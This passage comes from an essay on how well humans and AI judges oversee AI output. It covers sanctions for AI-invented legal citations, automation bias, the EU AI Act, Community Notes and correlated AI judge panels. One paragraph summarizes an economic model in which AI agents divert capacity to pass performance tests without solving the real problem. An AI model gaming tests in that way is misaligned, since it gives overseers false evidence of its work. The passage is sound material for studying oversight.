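Rodriguez (2026) reviewed federal cases in *Harboring No Hallucinations* and also concluded that sanctions had failed to deter lawyers. Individual fines had ranged from $250 to $7,500. That review ends in late 2025, and the number of new cases in Charlotin's database has since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, which will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. If that is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before.

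Some courts have made the penalty easier to predict. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes an Oregon fee schedule under which a brief with 15 false citations and nine invented quotations would have cost its author $16,500, which is consistent with $500 per citation and $1,000 per quotation. The court capped the fine at $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures.

Suppose a lawyer needs two minutes, worth $10, to look up one citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents, and the newest of them, GPT-5.1, got 6.57% of its citations wrong in the most obvious ways. If courts catch every false citation, leaving one unchecked costs her an average of

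6.57% × $500 = $33.

Checking is therefore worthwhile if courts catch at least 30% of errors. But the best version, from 2024, had an error rate of 1.23%. At that rate, the expected fine is about $6, and checking would not be worthwhile even if courts caught every error.

A lawyer can also lose clients or her licence, so she has more reason to check than the fine alone gives her. Yet some lawyers don't check even when someone else is certain to look. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes how a court filing exposed fake cases in a brief by lawyers for a US campaign group, who then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. It is unlikely that they skipped the checks because they had weighed the risk of being caught and thought it worth taking.

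Penalties also fall mostly on errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, but they have to read the case to tell whether it supports the argument. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* quotes a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a diligent lawyer must do more than confirm that citations are real and "must also read and reason." *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that California's bar and Texas have proposed rules that spell out the duty to verify citations. Lawyers already had that duty, so such rules will mainly help those who didn't realize that an AI can invent cases.

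### Accountable for what?

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. People may miss a problem because the aid gave no alert, or follow its advice when better evidence contradicts it. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but those who had to answer for their speed or for a separate tracking task did not show the same improvement.

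An employee may therefore be accountable and still have no reason to check. If her manager asks only how many files she has cleared, holding her accountable will lead her to clear more files.

Professionals responded less than students did. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposed accountability had no significant effect on pilots in simulated flights. Pilots may already feel so responsible for every flight that a researcher's instruction adds little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Wilkins cites a later experiment, by Shah and Bliss in 2017, as further evidence that accountability can improve performance.

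Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, don't know which answer their audience prefers, and expect questions about how they reached a decision as well as whether it was right. A lawyer knows in advance that she is responsible, but she usually has to explain how she checked her citations only if someone finds a mistake. A supervisor could come closer to meeting these conditions by picking two filings a week at random and asking to see the notes from checking them.

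### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that build these systems. They must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

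A separate article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, and until December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems.

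These requirements address skill and authority better than effort or incentive. An overseer who understands automation bias may still rush if they have 200 applications to clear by five o'clock. The students in the phone-app experiment described earlier knew exactly which apps to refuse, but after three weeks they were approving far more of them. Article 14 sets no target for how many errors an overseer should catch, so a company could comply on paper without ever planting errors to test its overseers.

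### Blame without control

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and then get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

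Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the technology is protected at the expense of its nearest operator. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although a valve had stuck open and the light on their control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close.

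A lawyer who receives a colleague's brief just before the deadline also has little control over it, and judges can take this into account. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but not on a third, who had received the filing at the last minute and taken responsibility for it anyway.

Human oversight can work when the overseer has her own information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had training, and they could weigh the score against what the caller had told them. Oversight rules also give someone the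 authority to reject a system's recommendation, and give people harmed by a decision someone to appeal to. Without such rules, a supplier could sell a system that its users can't override. These benefits are reasons to keep the rules, but they depend on conditions that many lay checkers don't have.

### Minimal review looks fair

An organization may not need to review decisions carefully to keep the public's trust. In two experiments reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation made each decision. Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer, even for a minimal review, closed this gap completely among White and conservative participants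 and partly among Black liberals.

A court that decides 10,000 bail cases a year would save about 4,700 hours by cutting each review from 30 minutes to two. If the public reacts as most participants did, the court would seem no less fair. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate, much as Green feared. But the experiments measured only how fair a procedure seemed. Courts also face more pressure than companies that screen job applicants, because a defendant wrongly refused bail has a lawyer and a strong reason to ask how long the judge spent on the case, while rejected applicants rarely learn how the company made its decision.

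### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to avoid it. In the earlier visa example, the travel agent would start checking the AI's answers if the law made her pay for her customer's lost holiday.

But the AI company may be able to prevent these errors for less than the agent can. Suppose it could remove the same errors by connecting its model to official visa rules for $50,000 a year. If the model answers a million visa questions a year, that is 5 cents a question, compared with 60 cents for the agent's check, so the company should be liable instead.

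The best way to check a legal citation depends on the type of error. Software can check whether a case exists, and the AI's maker can build that check in once for every user, including people without a lawyer. It is harder to automate checking whether the case supports the argument. An agent based on GPT-5 that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84% of planted citation errors, but judging by its scores, around six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models probably do better, but for now a lawyer who has to understand the argument anyway is in a good position to check this by reading the case.

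Liability has little effect on someone who can't pay. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer who owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including a $7,500 penalty for citing four invented cases. She had paid none of the court-ordered penalties by her disciplinary hearing, and Ohio's Supreme Court later suspended her indefinitely.

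Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, shows that companies do not necessarily spend too little on verification, even though others bear part of the harm. In this economic model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a performance test without solving the real problem. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and the score on the unauthorized task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely. Each firm treats that risk as fixed because its own agent hardly affects it.

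Suppose every firm then buys more verification, which weakens its agent's incentive to divert capacity. The agents do more useful work, so firms want more employees to work alongside them. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they resume some of the diversion. The remaining improvement may not be worth the extra spending, so more verification alone doesn't necessarily make people better off.

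Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, because it lowers diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful output. Firms in the model may therefore spend too much on AI relative to checking it, even where more checking alone would not help. The wage effect depends on the strong assumption that agents respond to profit, and the model does not include tired or careless human checkers. The model is better as evidence that more verification is not always worth buying than as a guide to how much a particular firm should buy.

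## Can many careless judgments add up to a good one?

An organization can ask many people and go with the majority instead of trying to make one checker careful. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this succeeds. His jury theorem covers votes between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and a very large one is almost certain to. If each voter's chance is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

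### When most voters don't look

Suppose a town council asks residents to vote on whether a figure in an AI-written report is right. Only 20% of them look it up, and they reach the correct verdict 80% of the time. The rest flip coins. The chance that any one vote is right is

20% × 80% + 80% × 50% = 56%.

One such vote is nearly worthless, but a majority of 101 is right about 89% of the time, because the random votes mostly cancel out while the informed votes lean toward the right answer. This is inefficient, since three residents who all looked would do slightly better.

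However, people who don't look usually accept what the AI wrote instead of voting at random. If the figure is wrong, only the residents who look and find the error then vote correctly, and they make up 20% × 80% = 16% of all residents. The table shows how often the majority is right in each case.

| Voters | Everyone looks | 20% look, the rest flip coins | 20% look, the rest accept a wrong figure |
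|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 56% | 16% |
| 3 | 90% | 59% | 7% |
| 11 | 99% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 89% | almost 0% |

People who accept a figure without checking it make correlated errors, because they all make the same mistake when the figure is wrong. Errors are also correlated when raters in a peer-prediction scheme all judge answers by length.

The council might not notice. When the AI is right, 96% of residents vote correctly, so if 90% of the AI's figures are right, the majority judges about 90% of them correctly too. That is slightly better than the coin-flippers, but the vote catches almost none of the AI's errors.

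Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when all voters err together. The average of n votes is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the council's case ρ is about 0.55, so 101 votes are worth fewer than two independent ones, and asking a thousand more residents would add almost nothing.

More than 62.5% of residents would have to look for the majority to reject a wrong figure reliably. A different voting rule would help more. About 4% of residents object to a right figure by mistake, and 16% object to a wrong one. If the council investigated whenever at least 10 of the 101 residents objected, it would catch 97% of wrong figures and raise a false alarm on fewer than 1% of right ones. The council should give objections more weight than acceptances, because every objection comes from someone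 who has looked, while most acceptances come from people who haven't.

This rule still needs about 20 people to look at each figure, and free riding could leave fewer than that. It also assumes that those who look make independent mistakes. If they all check who published the figure but not which town it describes, nobody will object when it describes the wrong town.

### Laypeople and fact-checkers

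Crowds can do well when there is no default answer to accept. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk and showed each the headlines and opening sentences of 20 news articles. The articles came from 207 that Facebook's software had flagged, for instance because they were widely shared or likely to be false. Half of the participants also saw each article's publisher. All participants rated each article's accuracy on seven scales, such as how true and how trustworthy it was, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. Three professional fact-checkers rated the same articles after reading them in full and researching their main claims.

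The fact-checkers agreed with each other only moderately. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all three put an article in the same category (such as true, misleading or false) only 49% of the time.

Allen and colleagues then simulated crowds of different sizes by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from their participants. Ratings from crowds of 8 who saw the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, and ratings from crowds of 12 who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither was significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Crowds of 22 who saw the publisher reached 0.66, which was significantly higher.

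That comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. By a rough calculation, the crowd of 22 would correlate at about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. That is still impressive for people who spent an average of 36 seconds on each article and did no research. At the rate they earned, ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

The result held even though nobody paid the participants extra for being accurate. One reason is that everyone had to give their own rating. Another is that the crowds were politically balanced, so opposing partisan errors could cancel out. Choosing only participants with more political knowledge roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers, but it didn't make large crowds significantly better.

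Crowds were less impressive at giving the verdict a platform needs when it decides whether to label an article. With 26 people who saw the publisher, the best cutoff classified articles as true or not true with 83% accuracy when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% when they hadn't. Individual participants often misjudged headlines, and Allen and colleagues expect that a highly inattentive crowd would do worse. The researchers also couldn't audit how Facebook had chosen the articles.

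Expecting the same from a crowd that checks an AI's work would be risky. Most of the headlines were implausible, so a reader could learn something just by looking at them. The wrong growth rate in the council's report looked plausible, and averaging the opinions of people who hadn't opened the source would not have exposed it.

### Community Notes

The largest working system of this kind is Community Notes, on the social network X. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average the ratings, because a large group with one political view could then publish whatever it liked. Instead, an algorithm looks for the values that best explain all the ratings in this equation:

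predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The rater term is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. The last term is large when the rater and the note have similar viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who tends to agree with whom. This term therefore accounts for support that comes from political agreement, and the note term measures the support that is left.

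Suppose 80 raters on the left call a note helpful and 20 on the right call it unhelpful. Its average rating is 0.8, so it would easily win a vote. To see what the algorithm does, set the overall mean to 0.4, ignore the rater terms, and give the left a viewpoint of −1 and the right a viewpoint of +1. A note term of 0.1 and a note viewpoint of −0.5 then explain every rating:

left: 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

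right: 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.5) = 0.

If the 20 raters on the right had also called the note helpful, its viewpoint would be 0 and its note term would be 0.6.

Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that X's main model labels a note helpful only if its note term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass some further tests. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the algorithm labels a note unhelpful if its note term is −0.08 or below. Notes with terms between these two thresholds need more ratings.

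A note also needs a fair number of ratings, because the algorithm treats each one as if it had started with about nine ratings that showed no support. Its note term is therefore roughly

average support × n / (n + 9),

where n is the number of ratings. A note whose average support is 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one whose average support is 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to publish a note together. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

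#### A shortage of raters

Most notes never appear. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X showed 91,670, or 10.7%. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, reports publishing 6%. The notes that do appear are often late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the time from writing a note to its being rated helpful had a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 hours. Laprevotte puts the average delay between the original post and the note's appearance at 26 hours, and cites findings that about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by the time a note appears.

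A lack of raters explains much of this. Laprevotte rebuilt the main model and examined about 530,000 notes that failed only because their note term was below 0.40. A third of them would eventually have passed if they had kept getting similar ratings. But among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes to publish a note if the evidence for it is stronger on eight measures than that for at least five notes that X published earlier. In a test on past data, this rule added nearly 36,000 notes. Of the ratings that the added notes received from users whom X had picked at random, 86% were "helpful", about the same as for the notes that only X's method published. But the rule made cheating easier. Five coordinated accounts could get 18% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4% under X's method.

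Community Notes avoids the council's problem because a user who doesn't look at a note doesn't count as approving it. But it depends on people who want to rate notes, some of them for political reasons, so it is weak evidence about what unmotivated checkers can do. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence on the note term once it has accounted for viewpoint, so a volunteer who skims counts as much as one who opens the source.

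Requiring support from both sides can also block true notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of a news agency's website, taken while the agency was updating the results. The agency, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI systems wrote notes to correct it, but none got enough support across viewpoints to appear.

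#### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. AI writers now write a large share of the notes, though volunteers' ratings still determine which ones appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the first seven months, found that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. Volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note that appeared, compared with 908 for every human one. The median time to a verdict was about six hours for both.

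By June 2026, a single AI writer run by X wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work for X, report these figures in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). They also report that the number of notes shown per day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers started.

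The higher success rate doesn't prove that AI writes better notes, because X's AI writer uses a model to pick posts that are likely to get a successful note, and it deletes notes that do badly at first so that volunteers don't waste ratings on them. Asking volunteers to do more than rate has worked poorly so far. In a newer feature, they suggest changes to an AI's draft and the AI revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revisions tended to improve these notes, but they were less likely to appear than notes written by AI alone or by people alone. Again, a major reason was that too few people took part.

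One of the models behind X's writer was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. As in RLHF, the model may learn to write notes that seem right to people who haven't opened the source. The viewpoint term makes it harder for a note to succeed by pleasing one side, but it does nothing about errors that neither side notices. Miller and colleagues cite a reassuring 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined.

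### Panels of AI judges

If too few people are willing to judge, a company can ask an AI model for a verdict several times and take the majority. This is cheap, and the model doesn't get tired. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the errors in such repeated verdicts are far from independent.

In one study, AI models chose the better of two answers in 419 pairs from a test designed to be tricky for judges. Each panel consisted of repeated samples from the same model, with some randomness in its output. The correlation between panel members' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Both ranges are above the 0.55 in the example of residents who accept the AI's figure by default.

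Larger panels therefore helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a panel of three and 48.2% as a panel of five. Under the jury theorem, independent votes from such a weak judge would have lowered the accuracy of a panel of five to about 43%, so correlation between the votes prevented that drop as well as removing the benefit of voting.

Even with a more accurate judge, correlation between votes can remove most of the benefit of asking repeatedly. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent votes is right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives only 81%. In their model, some questions are much harder for the judge than others. When the correlation is high, the judge gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so asking again usually produces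 the same answer. The formula predicted the accuracy of real panels to within about two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine.

Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also did worse than independent votes would have. They give correlations only for single-model panels, so it isn't clear how much mixing models helped. The models in a mixed panel all received the same instructions, and they may share biases, such as favoring longer answers. Human judges who read the same debate before voting could also make correlated errors, because one misleading argument may persuade many of them.

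Some shared biases are easier to deal with. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A company could show half the panel the answers in reverse order so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out, as partisan errors can in a balanced crowd. Reversing the order wouldn't help if every model rates the same false claim as true. In that case, the panel needs a member with different information, such as a program that looks up the source.

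## Do explanations and citations help people catch errors?

Instead of recruiting more checkers, a designer can try to make mistakes easier to spot by having the AI explain its answers or cite its sources. For years, however, experiments repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In a 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were on tasks such as deciding whether a review was favourable and answering questions from a law school entrance exam. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

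In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that the explanations saved no work, whereas another theory was that people trust anything that comes with an explanation. To check a written argument about an exam passage, a person has to read the passage, and after that she might as well answer the question herself. The review task was so easy that an explanation could hardly make it easier.

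### Explanations that save work

The maze experiments described earlier tested this idea. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

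The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong exits in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the route made no difference in the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It seemed to help in the medium mazes, though that could have been due to chance, and it clearly helped in the largest ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effects as model coefficients, which appear to be log odds. If they are, the table shows how much each change reduced the odds of accepting a wrong exit in the largest mazes.

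| Change | Odds divided by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of the exit alone | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Someone who accepted half of the wrong exits would accept about 15% if their odds of doing so were divided by 5.7. The experiment with bonuses also compared people with and without highlighted routes, and the routes divided the odds by about 12. Making the check easier therefore had a much larger effect than multiplying the bonus by fifty.

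In the version that made errors most obvious, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that habit does not make people go along with an answer they can see is wrong. People could also choose between a higher reward without an explanation and a lower reward with one, and they gave up about 2 cents more per maze for a highlighted route than for written directions, which were harder to check.

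A highlighted route is unusually good evidence, because an unbroken path from the start to an exit proves that the exit is real. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If an AI highlights the words that led it to call a review favourable, the reader learns something about the AI but still has to judge the review. The paper also argues that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. Vasconcelos was more hopeful but told Stanford HAI that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task.

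In the maze task, the explanation for every wrong answer also contained a visible error. An explanation of the council's report on a second clinic could have been just as clear without showing that the growth rate came from the wrong town.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know that. They could open Theta's sources but not search the web.

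| Theta's response | Participants accepted right answers | Participants accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

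Explanations can still help people get more questions right overall, so these results are not a reason for chatbots to stop giving them. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get 69% of the questions right with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. The explanation would lead them to accept more of Theta's errors but keep them from rejecting many correct answers. Sources alone would give better results only if Theta were right less than about 57% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the more accurate Theta would do best, with 90%, so a measure of overreliance is a poor guide to design on its own.

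Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions helped, but most participants missed or ignored them, even though the explanations were only a paragraph long and needed no special knowledge.

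People who opened a source still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to open a source, so the difference may partly be because more careful people were more likely to open one. Readers who open a link to a whole web page also have to find the relevant line themselves.

All of Theta's sources were real and relevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when citations are irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some received answers without citations, and others received answers with one or five. For some of the people who received citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with random ones from other participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

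Citations raised participants' trust in answers even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for only about 10% of the answers with citations. When they did this for a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. Random citations therefore seem to raise trust mainly because few people look at them.

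The experiment by Ding and colleagues shows that people treat a citation as a sign of quality before they know what the source contains, so a company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings may reward irrelevant citations. The experiment measured trust and did not record which answers were wrong, so it can't show how many errors people accepted because of a random citation.

### Help for paid fact-checkers

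Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to give human raters evidence without leading them to a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked Prolific workers to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as a measure of confidence.

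The AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of the workers was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest was right about 89.3% of all the sentences, and required people to check only 15% of them.

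This is a better use of repeated AI verdicts than the majority votes described earlier, because disagreement between a model's answers can show where a person is needed. Checking for disagreement can't catch errors the model makes every time. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

The team next looked for ways to help the workers with the hard sentences. In a talk called *Scalable Oversight* (2024), Sophie Bridgers explained that an overall gain in accuracy can hide harm, because an assistant may make raters more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The team therefore showed different groups of workers different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, and looked separately at the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

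Only the version that showed the AI's search results and selected quotes, without its reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy overall. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, it raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences the AI had misjudged, workers did about as well as without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at around 85%, but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing only the search results, without selected quotes, made no clear difference.

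Like the preselected passages in the study of popular-science articles, the quotes saved people from searching but didn't tell them what to conclude, which is probably why they helped.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the team combined the AI's confident verdicts with verdicts from workers who saw the quotes. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because many workers had already done the task in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided workers had become much better at the task, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the quotes no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. Help that suits beginners can therefore hinder more skilled workers, so an employer would have to keep testing whether it works.

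*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar evidence. Its participants answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made participants more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when participants answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

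### Thinking before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make the user think before she can rely on the AI. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to make themselves think, and researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. A program might make the user write down her own answer before it shows the AI's, or make her wait for the AI's advice. If her written answer differs from the AI's, she has to notice the disagreement and decide which is right.

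In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several forcing functions with ordinary explanations in a task about the calories and ingredients of meals. People accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing functions but, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, they also accepted correct advice less often.

That drawback can outweigh the benefit if the AI is accurate. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000. If a forcing function leads users to correct 10 of these errors but also to replace 20 right answers with wrong ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 60. The method makes more sense where the AI is often wrong or where users know the subject well.

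Users tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can reduce performance. An employer can insist on an unpopular design, but a company that sells a chatbot to the public has little reason to adopt one, and many users would turn it off, as they do permission prompts.

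The people who benefited most were those with a high need for cognition, the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. This is discouraging for oversight by unmotivated laypeople. A program can make a user type her own answer before she sees the AI's, but someone who dislikes the effort will probably type a guess and then accept what the AI says.

### Cognitive surrender

Even when checking is easy, people may not think to do it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

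In the first experiment, 359 people solved the puzzles in a laboratory. Some could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. They were also more confident than people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

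When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, and it includes puzzles where people never opened the chat.

Many such puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. So the effort of checking probably doesn't explain all of the errors, though it might in a large maze. Someone who is satisfied with the answer has no reason to check it. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since a 30-second limit in a second experiment lowered accuracy but did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice.

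In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback. The table shows the share of puzzles each group solved.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
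| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

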